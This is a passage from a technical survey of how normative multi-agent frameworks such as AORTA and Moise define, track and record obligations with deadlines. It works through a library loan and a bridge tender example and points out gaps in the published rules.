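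Jensen and colleagues add obligations to an earlier version of this logic. With the notation slightly simplified, their definition is:

```
M, rt, i ⊨ O_r(p < δ | c)  iff
  (1)  for some α:  M, rt(i+1) ⊨ c ∧ org(rea(α,r))
                    and  M, rt, i+1 ⊨ O_rea(α,r)(p < δ),   or
  (2)  M, rt(i+1) ⊨ ¬c  and  M, rt, i+1 ⊨ O_r(p < δ | c)

M, rt, i ⊨ O_rea(α,r)(p < δ)  iff
  (3)  M, rt(i+1) ⊨ ¬p ∧ ¬δ  and  M, rt, i+1 ⊨ O_rea(α,r)(p < δ),   or
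  (4)  M, rt(i+1) ⊨ p ∧ ¬δ ∧ AG ¬viol(α,r,p),   or
  (5)  M, rt(i+1) ⊨ ¬p ∧ AG(δ ∧ viol(α,r,p))
```

Here M is the whole model and ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true at the place on its left. The expression org(rea(α,r)) means that agent α plays role r, and viol(α,r,p) means that α, in that role, has violated its obligation to achieve p. In words, the clauses are:

1. In the next state, the condition holds and some agent plays the role, and that agent has an activated obligation.
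2. In the next state, the condition does not hold, and the conditional obligation continues to wait.
3. In the next state, neither the objective nor the deadline has come about, and the activated obligation continues.
4. In the next state, the objective holds and the deadline has not come, and the agent will never count as having violated the obligation.
5. In the next state, the objective does not hold and the deadline has come, and both the deadline and the violation will hold forever.

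Clauses 2 and 3 apply the definition again at the next state, so evaluating it means following a path state by state. Suppose a reader called Bob borrows a book on Monday and has to return it before Friday. Clause 2 covers the days before the loan, clause 1 activates his obligation on Monday, and clause 3 keeps it active through Tuesday and Wednesday. If he returns the book on Thursday, clause 4 applies. If he still has it on Friday, clause 5 applies.

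The states in this logic are the agents' mental states, so "returned" strictly means that the agents believe the book is back. If Bob pushes the book through the letterbox unnoticed, it does not yet count as returned.

Clause 5 requires the deadline to stay true once it has become true. "Friday has begun" would therefore work as a deadline, but "it is Friday" would not, because it stops being true on Saturday. The first two clauses do not cover the case where the condition becomes true while nobody holds the role. The conditional obligation then counts as false, though one would expect it to remain pending until someone takes up the role.

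The outer line of the published definition requires the clauses to hold at every position on the path, which is too strong if taken literally. If Bob returns the book on Thursday, then by Friday p and δ are both true, and none of clauses 3 to 5 covers that combination. The definition works as intended if one starts checking the clauses at the activation and stops at the first fulfilment or violation.

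### Templates and instances

The library's formula contains the variables Book and Deadline, so it is a template for many obligations. When Bob borrows *1984*, his activated obligation is an instance that concerns one agent and one book. Chopra and Singh (2016) draw the same distinction between a norm's schema and its instances in *Custard*, a language for computing the states of norms from databases. Each instance has its own history, but the general norm does not change. For example, Bob may have violated his obligation to return *1984* while another reader, Carol, has fulfilled hers to return *Emma*.

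The condition borrowed(Book) has no variable for the borrower, so Bob's loan makes it true for every reader, including Carol. For the template to be filled in correctly, a designer would have to write something like borrowed(Reader, Book) and make sure that Reader stands for the agent who holds the role. The condition also doesn't supply a value for Deadline, which remains blank in Bob's activated obligation. In GUCON, every variable in the obliged action must also appear in the rule's condition, because otherwise one rule would stand for infinitely many. In the hospital example, the condition also computes the deadline by adding 12 hours to the time of discharge. Similarly, the library's condition could look up the due date of the loan.

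Jensen and colleagues assume that each instance can become active only once. So if Bob returns *1984* and borrows it again a year later, the second loan creates no obligation unless the designer includes a loan number in the formula.

Rent raises a related problem, and *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) criticises an earlier logic of deadlines for failing to handle it. In that logic, an agent that had once done what it was obliged to do could never be in violation, so a tenant who had paid once could miss every later payment without violating the obligation. Clause 4 has the same effect if the objective is simply paid(rent). Writing paid(rent, june) avoids this by giving each month its own objective.

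Mellema and Dignum instead label each violation with the norm, the agent and the time, so a tenant can violate the same norm repeatedly. Their solution also has a drawback, as it allows only one pending deadline per norm. A tenant therefore has no obligation to pay June's rent until they have paid May's or the deadline for May's has passed. To plan ahead, a tenant would need another way to represent June's rent.

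### States and actions

If Carol returns *1984* for Bob, he has fulfilled his obligation, because obligations in AORTA concern states. Jensen and colleagues considered a logic in which Bob himself must see to it that the book is returned, but thought it counterintuitive to punish him when someone else had already returned it. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) also treats what is obligatory as a state, such as the door being locked. In that paper, a state is obligatory if it holds in every situation where the agent's obligations are fulfilled.

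Mellema and Dignum instead hold that an agent violates an obligation at the deadline if it has not itself seen to it that the result comes about. They work on social simulations, in which agents react to one another's conduct, so it matters who was responsible for what.

I think Jensen and colleagues are right about library books, but their approach would give the wrong answer for a student who is obliged to write a thesis. If the objective is that a thesis exists, the student can fulfil the obligation by paying someone else to write it. A designer who foresees this problem can prevent it by including the author in the description of the state, as in written_by(bob, thesis). Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their obligations cannot distinguish between ways of reaching the same state.

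Other systems attach obligations directly to actions. In GUCON, an obligation specifies an agent, an action and the thing acted on, such as Dr Smith, signing and Alice's diagnostic report. This suits GUCON's purpose of checking a log of who did what and when. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) also uses actions for the condition. In its earthquake scenario, detecting poison in the water triggers an obligation to stop distributing it, with a time limit of 2 units and a penalty of 10 for violation. The time limit runs from the end of the triggering action.

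Since actions in this model take time, its designers also have to specify whether the agent must finish the required action by the deadline or only start it. An obligation to achieve a state does not need this distinction, because the state either holds at the deadline or does not. The model also assumes that the agent knows every available action, which is reasonable for one agent planning its own work but much less reasonable in an open system.

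### The burnt book and the missing deadline

Suppose Bob burns the book on Tuesday. Jensen and colleagues use this as an example of a clear violation, since he can no longer return it. Under their own definition, however, there is no violation until Friday. The book is not back and the deadline has not come, so clause 3 keeps the obligation active even though Bob cannot fulfil it.

It would be natural to declare a violation as soon as no path leads to a returned book, which temporal logic can express as AG ¬returned. But the definition does not allow this formula as a deadline. The condition, objective and deadline can each describe only what agents currently believe, want or have recorded about the organisation, not what might happen later. What the designer can do is add the fire to the deadline:

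O_reader(returned(Book) < (due(Book) ∨ destroyed(Book)) | borrowed(Book)).

Bob's obligation is then violated on Tuesday, but it would also be violated if lightning had struck his house. Someone has to decide whether destroying a book should violate the obligation or cancel it, and AORTA's formula has no condition for cancelling it. Mellema and Dignum list a separate deactivation condition among the things a norm needs. For example, a rule about litter in a public square applies to an agent from when it enters the square until it leaves.

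Chopra and Singh treat a duty as violated when its condition has occurred and its objective can no longer occur. This seems right for the fire, but software still has to detect that the objective has become impossible. In *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025), a system for programming BDI agents, an event counts as failed only at the end of its time limit, so there too the failure would not register until Friday.

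A deadline may also never come, since AORTA permits the deadline ⊥, a formula that is always false. On a path where Bob never returns the book, clause 3 then applies forever. The definition does not settle whether the obligation holds on such a path, because whether it holds in each state depends only on whether it holds in the next. Jensen and colleagues add in prose that the obligation can never be violated. Akaichi and colleagues accept the same result for a doctor who has to share a treatment plan once the laboratory results are ready, with no time limit, so the doctor could put this off indefinitely without a violation.

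Mellema and Dignum exclude such cases by defining an obligation to exist only if its deadline eventually arrives on every path. This is tidier, but the designer has to know that the deadline will come, which is easy to guarantee for a date but not for an event that depends on what agents choose to do.

### Duties to keep something true

The ban on combining two roles failed because AORTA's obligations only require an agent to make something true at least once. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, calls these achievement obligations and distinguishes them from maintenance obligations, whose content must hold at every moment while they are in force. A duty to return a book is an achievement obligation, while speed limits and most prohibitions are maintenance obligations.

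Speed limits run into the same trouble as the ban on combining roles. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, give the example of a norm that applies when a car enters a road, requires a speed below 50 km/h, and ends when the car leaves the road. Translated directly into AORTA's notation, this becomes

O_driver(speedBelow50 < outOfRoad | inRoad).

A car that enters the road at 40 km/h fulfils this obligation almost at once. It can then accelerate to 120 km/h without violating anything, because a fulfilled obligation can no longer be violated.

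The deadline has a different function in the two kinds of duty. The borrower fails if the deadline arrives before the duty is fulfilled, while the driver is released when it arrives and can violate the duty only before then. A maintenance version of the definition would therefore need different clauses. The duty continues while p is true and δ has not arrived. The agent violates it if p becomes false before δ, and complies if p stays true until δ.

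A designer who has only achievement obligations can instead oblige a speeding driver to slow down within, say, ten seconds. But this rule is more lenient because it permits any number of nine-second bursts of speeding.

Governatori also identifies a difficulty with expressing maintenance in temporal logic alone. The obvious translation of "always stay below 50" is G speedBelow50, which is false if the car is doing 60. Describing the violation would require asserting both G speedBelow50 and that the speed is not below 50, which is a contradiction. AORTA avoids this by recording violations with a separate predicate.

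### Milestones as deadlines

AORTA also uses conditional obligations to order work. OperA divides an organisation's activity into scenes, each with partly ordered milestones (which it calls landmarks). Jensen and colleagues translate each milestone into an obligation, with the milestones just before it as the condition and those just after it as the deadline. For consecutive milestones a, b and c, the obligation for b is O(b < c | a).

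Their larger example has nine milestones, λ1 to λ9, in three scenes. In the first scene, λ1 comes before both λ2 and λ3, which can happen in either order, and both come before λ4. The work then continues in one of two alternative scenes. One consists of λ5 followed by λ6. The other consists of λ7 and λ8, in either order, followed by λ9. The translation is as follows:

| Achieve | Once this holds | Before this happens |
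|---|---|---|
| λ1 | always true (⊤) | λ2 or λ3 |
| λ2 | λ1 | λ4 |
| λ3 | λ1 | λ4 |
| λ4 | λ2 and λ3 | λ5, λ7 or λ8 |
| λ5 | λ4 | λ6 |
| λ6 | λ5 | never (⊥) |
| λ7 | λ4 | λ9 |
| λ8 | λ4 | λ9 |
| λ9 | λ7 and λ8 | never (⊥) |

The first milestone has no predecessor, so its obligation is active from the start. When several milestones must all precede another, as λ2 and λ3 must precede λ4, the condition joins them with "and". When several milestones come next, the deadline joins them with "or", because reaching any one of them means the work has moved on. The last milestone of each alternative has no successor and therefore no deadline, so Jensen and colleagues advise the designer to add a real one by hand.

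The translation does not preserve the choice between the scenes. Once the agents reach λ4, the obligations for λ5, λ7 and λ8 all become active, although either scene would be enough. If the agents choose the first alternative, the obligations for λ7 and λ8 remain active indefinitely. They are never violated, because the agents never reach λ9, but an agent that looks up its obligations will find two that nobody needs it to fulfil.

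### What is odd about event deadlines

Unlike a fixed time such as midnight on Friday, a milestone arrives only if someone achieves it, so an obligation with a milestone as its deadline restricts the order of the work but not its speed. If every agent stops after λ1, the obligations for λ2 and λ3 stay active forever and nobody violates anything. In effect, O(λ2 < λ4 | λ1) forbids reaching λ4 before λ2 but doesn't require anyone to reach λ2, although one would normally expect an obligation to do so.

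Blame can also fall on the wrong agent. Jensen and colleagues apply the translation to the tender for a building contract, in which a contractor must finalise the invitation to bid before its publication. Another role, the publication body, is responsible for publishing it. If the publication body publishes a half-finished invitation, the deadline arrives before the contractor has met the objective, so the contractor is in violation even though the publication body acted too early. This problem does not arise when the same agent controls both steps. For example, an evaluator who must check that a bid complies with the rules before evaluating it can violate the obligation only by evaluating too soon.

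The tender example also gives bidders two obligations with the same objective. They must submit a bid before the compliance check and before a fixed time. The combination is sensible because the first obligation sets the order and the second prevents delay. But suppose a bidder, Alice, submits after the fixed time and before the compliance check. She has violated the second obligation and fulfilled the first. Clause 5 then requires viol(alice, bidder, submitted) to be true forever, while clause 4 requires it never to be true again. The contradiction arises because the record of a violation includes the agent, the role and the objective but not the deadline. A designer could remove the contradiction by adding the deadline to the record, much as Mellema and Dignum add the norm and the time.

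### Commitments as an alternative

The library's formula identifies who has to return the book but not to whom they owe it. A commitment has both a debtor, who has to bring something about, and a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it. Chopra and Singh treat norms in general as expectations that one party has of another. If a hospital commits to a patient to encrypt the patient's records, the patient is entitled to demand an account of whether it has done so.

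In Azorus, a commitment has up to three clauses, which describe what creates it, what makes it binding and what discharges it. In one example, a seller's offer creates a commitment to the buyer. The commitment becomes binding, or "detached", if the buyer pays at least the asking price within 5 seconds, and the seller discharges it by shipping the goods within 5 seconds of the payment. If the buyer does not pay in time, the commitment expires without being violated. If the buyer pays and the seller does not ship, the seller has violated it.

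The binding condition resembles c in AORTA's formula, except that it has a time limit of its own. An AORTA obligation waits for its condition indefinitely unless the designer builds a limit into the condition. (GUCON uses the word "expired" differently, for any obligation whose deadline has passed, including one that the agent fulfilled.)

The main argument for commitments is that they can work without a central authority. The parties can observe offers, payments and shipments, so each agent can work out from its own record who owes what. Chopra and colleagues object that Moise ties commitments tightly to agents' goals, and that the shared objects in the JaCaMo platform encourage centralisation. Commitments also let agents choose the order of their actions. In the sales example, the seller may ship before or after receiving payment, and the protocol allows 658 different complete sequences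 of sending and receiving messages.

The argument for attaching obligations to roles is that an organisation often needs particular work done, whether or not anyone has offered to do it. An evaluator ought to evaluate the bids on time because the role requires it, and a new evaluator takes over this duty without negotiating it with each bidder. The connection with goals that Chopra and colleagues criticise is useful for the same reason, since an agent can use it to identify its part of the shared work.

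The two approaches are closer than this dispute suggests. Creditors in Custard can be organisations, so a designer could represent Bob's obligation as a commitment to the library, or add a creditor to AORTA's formula. The greater difference is that commitments typically arise from what agents say to one another, while role obligations come from a specification written in advance.

This difference matters when nobody wants to go first. In the sales example, the buyer can also commit to pay if the seller ships. If the seller then waits for the money while the buyer waits for the goods, both commitments expire, no sale takes place, and neither agent has violated anything. Chopra and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a problem, because the agents were free not to trade, and a buyer who trusts the seller or has little at stake may choose to pay first. That reasoning suits a market, but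 an organisation that exists to deliver goods would do better to give one of the roles an obligation to act first, with a date as its deadline.

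## How an agent tracks obligations in AORTA

An obligation has little effect unless some program detects when it begins and whether the agent meets it in time. In AORTA, each agent does this by running its own copy of the AORTA component, which records the agent's obligations and those of the other agents it knows about. *AORTA* (Jensen and Dignum, 2014) introduced a simpler component without obligations, which could only generate options, such as taking up a role, and act on them.

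### Four stores and one cycle

The component works with four stores of data, which together make up the agent's mental state:

| Store | Symbol | Query | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Σa | bel(φ) | Bob has submitted a bid |
| Goals | Γa | goal(φ) | Find the best bid |
| Organisational beliefs | Σo | org(φ) | Bob is a bidder |
| Options | Γo | opt(φ) | Become an evaluator |

The query bel(φ) succeeds if φ is in the store, and ¬bel(φ) succeeds if φ is not. A librarian agent that has no information about a book therefore gets the same answer, when it checks whether the book has been returned, as one that knows the book is still out.

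The AORTA component attaches to a cognitive agent, such as one written in Jason, a language for programming BDI agents. Its beliefs and goals are copies of the host agent's, and Jensen and colleagues built a software bridge that passes changes in both directions. The organisational beliefs and options exist only inside the component, so a programmer can add the component without rewriting the agent's plans.

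One full cycle is

Org ::= Check\*; Ext; Obl; Opt; Act

where a semicolon means "then" and an asterisk means that the step repeats until nothing changes:

1. **Check.** The component reads incoming messages and stores their contents.
2. **Ext.** It takes in changes from outside, such as a new reading of the clock.
3. **Obl.** It works out which obligations have begun, which have missed their deadline and which have reached their objective.
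4. **Opt.** It generates options.
5. **Act.** It executes at most one action.

The host agent's own cycle runs next. Running the two cycles in turn prevents the beliefs from changing halfway through an AORTA cycle. But the host runs less often, which Jensen and colleagues note may be inefficient in a fast-changing environment.

### The three obligation rules

The organisational beliefs contain three kinds of facts about obligations. The fact cond(R, p, δ, c) is a conditional obligation from the specification. It becomes obl(α, R, p, δ) once it applies to a particular agent α, and viol(α, R, p) means that α has violated it. Three rules add and remove these facts. Each rule has its premises above the line and the resulting change below it.

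```
Obl-Activated
rea(α,R) ∈ Σo     cond(R,p,δ,c) ∈ Σo     bel(c)     ¬bel(p)
-------------------------------------------------------------
add obl(α,R,p,δ) to Σo

Obl-Violated
obl(α,R,p,δ) ∈ Σo     bel(δ)     ¬bel(p)
-------------------------------------------------------------
add viol(α,R,p) to Σo

Obl-Satisfied
obl(α,R,p,δ) ∈ Σo     bel(p)
-------------------------------------------------------------
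delete obl(α,R,p,δ) from Σo
```

In words:

- **Obl-Activated** applies when α plays role R, the specification has a conditional obligation for R, and the agent running the component believes the condition but not the objective. The component then records that α has the obligation.
- **Obl-Violated** applies when α has an obligation and the agent believes that the deadline has come but does not believe the objective. The component then records a violation.
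- **Obl-Satisfied** applies when α has an obligation and the agent believes the objective. The component then deletes the obligation.

The component applies the rules in that order, each as many times as possible. A rule applies only if it would change something, so the component cannot record the same violation twice.

Suppose a library reader has to return a book before Friday. The loan adds an obl fact, and a return on Thursday deletes it. If Friday comes first, the component adds a viol fact and leaves the obl fact in place. A return the following Tuesday deletes the obl fact, but the viol fact stays, because none of the three rules deletes violations. The two facts together therefore show where the reader stands:

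| obl recorded? | viol recorded? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The obligation is active |
| Yes | Yes | The deadline has passed and the book is still out |
| No | Yes | The reader returned the book late |
| No | No | The reader returned it in time, or never had the obligation |

Jensen and colleagues delete fulfilled obligations so that agents can easily tell them from active ones. As the last row shows, the records are then the same for a reader who has met an obligation and one who never had it.

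In all three rules, α can be any agent. AORTA has no central mechanism for detecting violations, so the agents have to detect one another's, and they can do this only if each applies the rules to every agent it knows.

Once an obligation is active, the rules no longer check whether α still plays the role. Jensen and colleagues describe giving up a role as telling the organisation to drop its expectations of the agent, but their rule for doing so deletes only the fact that the agent plays the role. This works for the auction, where a buyer should not escape a debt by resigning, but it works less well for an evaluator who hands over to a colleague, because the old obligation would still apply to the evaluator.

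### From an obligation to an action

An agent can act on a recorded obligation only after the Opt step turns it into an option the agent can choose. If the agent has an obligation to achieve p, and the specification lists p as an objective, the Objective rule adds the option obj(p). The other four option rules add the options described earlier: taking up a role, giving one up, asking the holder of another role to achieve an objective (the Delegate rule), and telling the holders of a dependent role about an achieved objective (the Inform rule).

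The programmer then decides how the agent responds, using the same "option : context → action" rules as for choosing a role. An agent may enact a role, deact it, commit to an objective, drop one or send a message. Jensen, for instance, gave his paper-writing agents a rule that commits them to any objective they are obliged to achieve. A narrower context could limit this commitment to cases where the agent has no preferable alternative.

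Committing to an objective adds it to the agent's goals, provided that it is not already a goal or a belief. The host agent then pursues it using its own plans. Jensen and colleagues traced this for a medic who has to find injured football fans in a building with one room. The commitment triggers a plan to visit the room. When the plan ends, Jason removes the goal, but the medic does not yet believe that the search is complete, so the component commits to the objective again. With no rooms left to visit, another plan adds the belief that the medic has found all the injured.

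If several action rules apply, the formal semantics does not specify which one is executed. The 2014 software executed the first matching rule in the program, so the programmer could set priorities by ordering the rules. An agent with two messages to send needs two cycles under the formal semantics, but the 2014 software could send both in one.

None of the published option or action rules removes an option after the agent has acted on it. This is harmless for roles and objectives, since the agent cannot enact the same role twice or commit to a goal it already has. But the agent could send the same message repeatedly. Jensen prevented this by having his agents keep a list of the messages they had sent and check it before sending another.

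### The bridge tender

Jensen and colleagues demonstrate the whole cycle with the tender for a building contract. Dave, the contractor, wants someone to build a bridge. Alice, Bob and Charlie are bidders, and their prices are 6, 10 and 12. Eve is the evaluator, and the lowest acceptable price wins. All five agents know which agent plays which role, and all believe

deadline(bridge, 5, 10, 15),

which gives the times by which the bids, the evaluations and the final decision are due. The obligations that matter most here are, in shortened form:

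```
O_bidder(submitted < time 5 | published)
O_evaluator(complies < evaluated | submitted)
O_evaluator(evaluated < time 10 | submitted)
```

A bidder must submit a bid before time 5. The evaluator must check that a bid complies with the rules before evaluating it, and must evaluate it before time 10. (None of the obligations listed for the example uses time 15 as a deadline, so a late decision would violate nothing.)

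In the article, the run goes as follows:

1. **Time 1.** Dave's tender is already public, so each bidder acquires an obligation to submit a bid, and every agent records all three obligations. Each bidder gets an option to submit and commits to it.
2. **Time 4.** Bob and Charlie submit their bids. Contractors depend on bidders for bids, so the Inform rule gives both of them an option to tell Dave, and they do.
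3. **Time 5.** Alice has not submitted a bid. Every agent records that she has violated her obligation.
4. **Later.** Alice submits her bid of 6. Dave sends all three bids to Eve, since evaluators depend on the contractor for them. Eve acquires obligations to check and evaluate each bid.
5. **Evaluation.** One of Eve's action rules commits her to checking a bid only if the bidder has not violated the duty to submit. She therefore skips Alice's bid, evaluates the other two, chooses Bob's and tells Dave.

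The violation leaves Alice's obligation in place, so she still has the option of submitting a bid after time 5. Excluding her costs Dave 4, the difference between her price and Bob's.

The rule that excludes late bids comes from Eve's programmer, not from AORTA. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that Eve might evaluate Alice's late bid anyway if that served her interests. Dave could then reject the bid, since he also has a record of the violation. Eve's decision depends on her action rules and on whether her records correctly show who was late.

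### False records of violation

The published rules do not give Eve the records she needs, a problem the article does not discuss. At time 5, she has a record of Bob's obligation and believes the deadline has come. She does not believe Bob has submitted a bid, because Dave has not yet told her. All the premises of Obl-Violated therefore hold, and her component records Bob as a violator, although he submitted his bid at time 4. It also records Charlie as a violator, for the same reason.

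When Dave's messages arrive, Obl-Satisfied deletes Bob's obligation but not his violation, so Eve can't distinguish Bob from a bidder who was late. Her action rule then excludes all three bids, and the tender has no winner unless Eve's own plans select one another way.

The rules would have allowed Dave to forward the two punctual bids immediately. He can send only one message per cycle, so this would take two cycles, and whether Eve received the bids in time would depend on how fast the agents run compared with the clock. She would have a little leeway. The component reads its messages before it checks obligations, so a bid that reached her in the same cycle as the news that it was time 5 would still count as punctual. But whether a bidder has violated an obligation should not depend on how quickly Dave forwards the bids.

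A different problem arises from the way the article writes the obligations. Bob's appears as

obl(bob, bidder, submitted(bridge, Bidder, Details), time(5)).

Alice's, Bob's and Charlie's obligations all have the same objective, in which Bidder and Details are variables without values. The article calls variable binding straightforward and does not explain it. Presumably, "Bidder" in Bob's obligation should stand for Bob. But in 2014 Jensen and colleagues stored and queried each agent's data in Prolog, a logic programming language, where a query with an unbound variable succeeds if any value makes it true. Under ordinary Prolog matching, Bob's bid would fulfil all three obligations. Dave would delete them at time 4, so Alice could not violate hers at time 5.

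The table shows whom each agent would record as a violator at time 5 under the two readings, given the bids it knows about:

| Agent | Bids it knows about | Violators if "Bidder" means the obliged agent | Violators if any bid will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | None | Alice, Bob, Charlie | Alice, Bob, Charlie |
| Bob | Bob's | Alice, Charlie | None |
| Charlie | Charlie's | Alice, Bob | None |
| Dave | Bob's and Charlie's | Alice | None |
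| Eve | None | Alice, Bob, Charlie | Alice, Bob, Charlie |

According to the article, every agent knows that Alice violated her obligation, and the example depends on her being the only violator. Only Dave's record shows this, and only under the first reading.

*Adding Organizational Reasoning to Agent-Based Simulations in GAMA* (Larsen, 2018) avoids the ambiguity. It carries AORTA's rules over, in the same order, to a platform for simulating social systems. For simplicity, it uses only rules without variables, so each case needs its own rule. In its hospital example, nurse n has to assess patient p before treatment, and the recorded obligation names both of them. This is manageable for a fixed set of agents, but an open tender would need new rules every time another firm joined.

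Eve's action rule also contains a mistake. Leaving out the parts that identify her as the evaluator, it amounts to this:

```
option:   check whether Bid complies with RFT
context:  Eve believes submitted(RFT, Bidder, Details), and
          has no record that Bidder violated the duty to submit Details
action:   commit to checking Bid
```

RFT stands for the request for tender, here the bridge. The rule doesn't connect Bid, the bid Eve is considering, with Details, the bid whose bidder she checks for violations. Alice's bid therefore passes the check if *any* bidder without a violation has submitted a bid. If Eve's records about Bob were correct, Alice's bid would pass because of his, which was on time, and Alice would win with her price of 6. Replacing "Details" with "Bid" corrects the rule.

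So Bob wins only if Dave forwards the punctual bids in time, each obligation identifies its own bidder, and Eve's rule connects the bid with the bidder. These repairs are small and don't change the general approach. When the article appeared, Jensen and colleagues had implemented only an earlier version of the framework and planned to add the complete rules, which may explain why nobody noticed the problems.

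Even after these repairs, the records would show a violation by Eve. Alice's late bid obliges Eve to evaluate it before time 10, and Eve violates that obligation by skipping it. Eve tells Dave which bid won, but the specification gives her no reason to tell him that she has evaluated the individual bids. At time 10 he therefore records three violations, although Eve has done her job properly. The designer could prevent this by limiting the obligation to bids that arrive on time and making the contractor depend on the evaluator for each evaluation.

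### Where the rules and the definition disagree

The temporal definition in the previous section specifies what should happen to an obligation along a possible history. In several cases, the three rules an agent uses to update its records give a different result.

Suppose that the objective and the deadline first hold at the same time, for example because Dave learns in the same cycle that Bob has submitted a bid and that it is time 5. None of the definition's clauses covers this case. Jensen and colleagues' prose explanation makes it a violation, since the objective did not come before the deadline. Under the rules, however, the obligation is fulfilled. Obl-Violated cannot apply because Dave believes that Bob has submitted a bid, and Obl-Satisfied deletes the obligation.

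Recording no violation is reasonable when an agent receives two pieces of news at once and cannot tell which event happened first, but the same rules also miss real violations. If Dave's component does not run between times 4 and 6, and Alice submits her bid late, at time 5.5, Dave finds the bid and the past deadline together and records no violation.

This assumes that Dave still believes time(5) at time 6. If each new clock reading replaces the old one, he goes straight from time(4) to time(6) and never believes that the deadline has come, so Alice incurs no violation even if she never bids. The definition rules this out by requiring a deadline to remain true, but Obl-Violated checks only the present moment. A designer should therefore write the deadline as "time 5 or later". However, the tender stays public after the deadline, so with this wording a firm that becomes a bidder at time 7,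 perhaps to compete for a different contract, would acquire the obligation to bid for the bridge and violate it in the same cycle.

When an agent achieves its objective late, the violation is permanent under both the rules and the definition. The rules also keep the obligation in place after the deadline until the agent achieves the objective, whereas the definition doesn't cover the obligation after a violation. The rules seem better here, because a borrower should still return an overdue book.

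AORTA does not record how late the agent was or whether anyone minded. In a thesis on electronic contracts, Lopes Cardoso instead gives obligations flexible time windows, represents temporal violations as explicit states and lets the party owed the obligation help monitor it. Such a system might let Dave accept a bid that arrived a minute late.

Suppose a reader borrows *1984*, returns it and borrows it again. Each instance of an obligation is assumed to become active only once, but Obl-Activated does not check whether the instance has been active before. If the agent keeps the belief returned(1984) as a fact about the past, the second loan creates no obligation. If it deletes the belief when the reader borrows the book again, the obligation becomes active a second time, which breaks the assumption but is what the library would want. Even then, a reader who returns the book late both times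 has only one violation on record, because the second viol fact would be identical to the first.

The definition and the rules also differ on who acquires an obligation when its condition comes true. The definition requires only that *some* agent playing the role acquires it, while the rules give it to every agent playing the role, as the tender requires.

Conditions about the organisation cause another mismatch. Jensen and colleagues suggest handling an overdue book with a further obligation to pay a fine, conditional on violation of the obligation to return the book. The violation is recorded in the organisational beliefs, but Obl-Activated tests the condition with bel(c), which covers only the ordinary beliefs. Taken literally, the rule would therefore never activate the obligation to pay. The definition allows conditions about the organisation, so making the rule test c directly would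 fix this.

Jensen and colleagues state that they had not formally connected the definition to the rules, and that showing the rules to be correct would take further work. They repeated this in a short summary in 2016. Connecting the two would require a proof that every run the rules can produce satisfies the definition. No such proof is possible for the published versions, because a run in which an objective and a deadline arrive together is a counterexample. The definition, the rules or both would have to change first.

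The definition is harder to fix for cases where agents disagree. It evaluates a formula in "the mental state of the agent", but each state of the system contains the mental states of all the agents. If Eve has a record that Bob violated his obligation and Dave does not, the definition does not determine whether Bob violated it.

### Differing views of the organisation

Jensen and colleagues do not consider differences between their agents' beliefs a particular problem, because people also have different views of the world. In their 2016 summary, they present the differences as an advantage that makes the approach more realistic.

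The defence works well for simulations, where the aim is to reproduce what people do. Larsen wants to model organisations such as hospitals, and a simulated nurse who has not heard about a new patient should behave as a real one would. The defence also works for many everyday beliefs. If Eve does not know that Dave has gone to lunch, she finds out when he does not answer, and little harm is done.

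Records of violations are different because agents act on them. Bob loses a contract over an event that never happened, and he has no way to correct the record. A human evaluator who wrongly thought that Bob was late would change her mind on seeing a dated receipt. But Eve's obligation rules never delete a violation, and the message telling her about Bob's bid does not include the submission time. People also distinguish between "he didn't send it" and "I haven't heard whether he sent it", but Obl-Violated does not. And people in an organisation usually have a way to settle important disagreements, such as a register or an appeal. AORTA reproduces the disagreements but provides no way to settle them, so the comparison with real life is incomplete.

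The agents may also have reasons to mislead one another. In the simplest version of the Check step, the component stores whatever a message contains, so Charlie could falsely tell Eve that Bob had violated his obligation, and she would keep that record permanently. Jensen and colleagues mention that a more sophisticated version could check whether the sender is trustworthy. The 2014 software treated messages as reliable. It also made such a check harder because, as Jensen and colleagues report, Jason's labels for the source of a belief are lost when the belief passes into AORTA.

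A designer can fix much of this while still letting each agent keep its own records. Bids could carry a submission time confirmed by Dave, and the Check step could delete a violation when such a confirmation arrives. The rule Obl-Violated would not record the violation again, because Eve would by then believe that Bob had submitted his bid, and the rule applies only to an agent without that belief. Or only Dave, who receives the bids directly, could record violations of the duty to submit and announce them to the others. A designer can also look for false records during testing, since the project's web page, DTU Compute's *AORTA*, says that the software displays each agent's mental state beside the rules that have fired.

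Giving Dave this job makes him a small central authority, at least for bids, and the other agents have to trust him. Moise centralises more by keeping the obligations in shared software, which passes them to the agents as beliefs, so Dave and Eve would both work from the same record.

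## How an organisation platform tracks obligations in Moise

In Moise, agents adopt roles, commit to missions and report finished goals by calling operations on an organisation platform. The platform uses these calls to work out the agents' obligations and then displays them. In AORTA, each agent works out for itself who is obliged to do what.

### From a role to a mission, and from a mission to its goals

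In the 2013 draft specification, Hübner defines a Moise norm as a tuple ⟨id, c, ρ, d, m, ttf⟩, made up of an identifier, an activation condition, a role, a type (obliged or permitted), a mission and a "time to fulfil". Once c holds, agents playing ρ are obliged or permitted to commit to mission m within ttf.

In the paper-writing organisation, Jaime is the editor and Jomi and Olivier are writers. Three of its norms divide up the work:

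| Norm | Condition | Role | Type | Mission | Time to fulfil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | none | editor | permitted | mMan (title, abstract, section titles, conclusion, whole paper) | none |
| n2 | none | writer | obliged | mCol (sections) | 1 day |
| n3 | none | writer | obliged | mBib (references) | 1 day |

The other five norms oblige the editor to respond when agents break rules or do well. (The program that accompanies this table in the draft swaps the labels n2 and n3. The labels here are those of the table.)

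An agent acquires its obligations in two steps. Its role first obliges it to commit to a mission, which can be called a commitment duty. Once it has committed, it must achieve each goal in the mission as that goal becomes enabled, which can be called a goal duty. Goal duties come from a general rule of the platform, not from the norms in the table. For example, Olivier has a day to commit to mBib because he is a writer. If he commits, he has an hour to compile the references once the sections are finished.

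The two steps let an agent refuse early. If Olivier ignores the duty to commit, he violates one obligation but never acquires the duty to compile the references. The other agents find out on the first day that nobody has taken on the references, instead of after they have written the paper.

### Translating the norms into NPL

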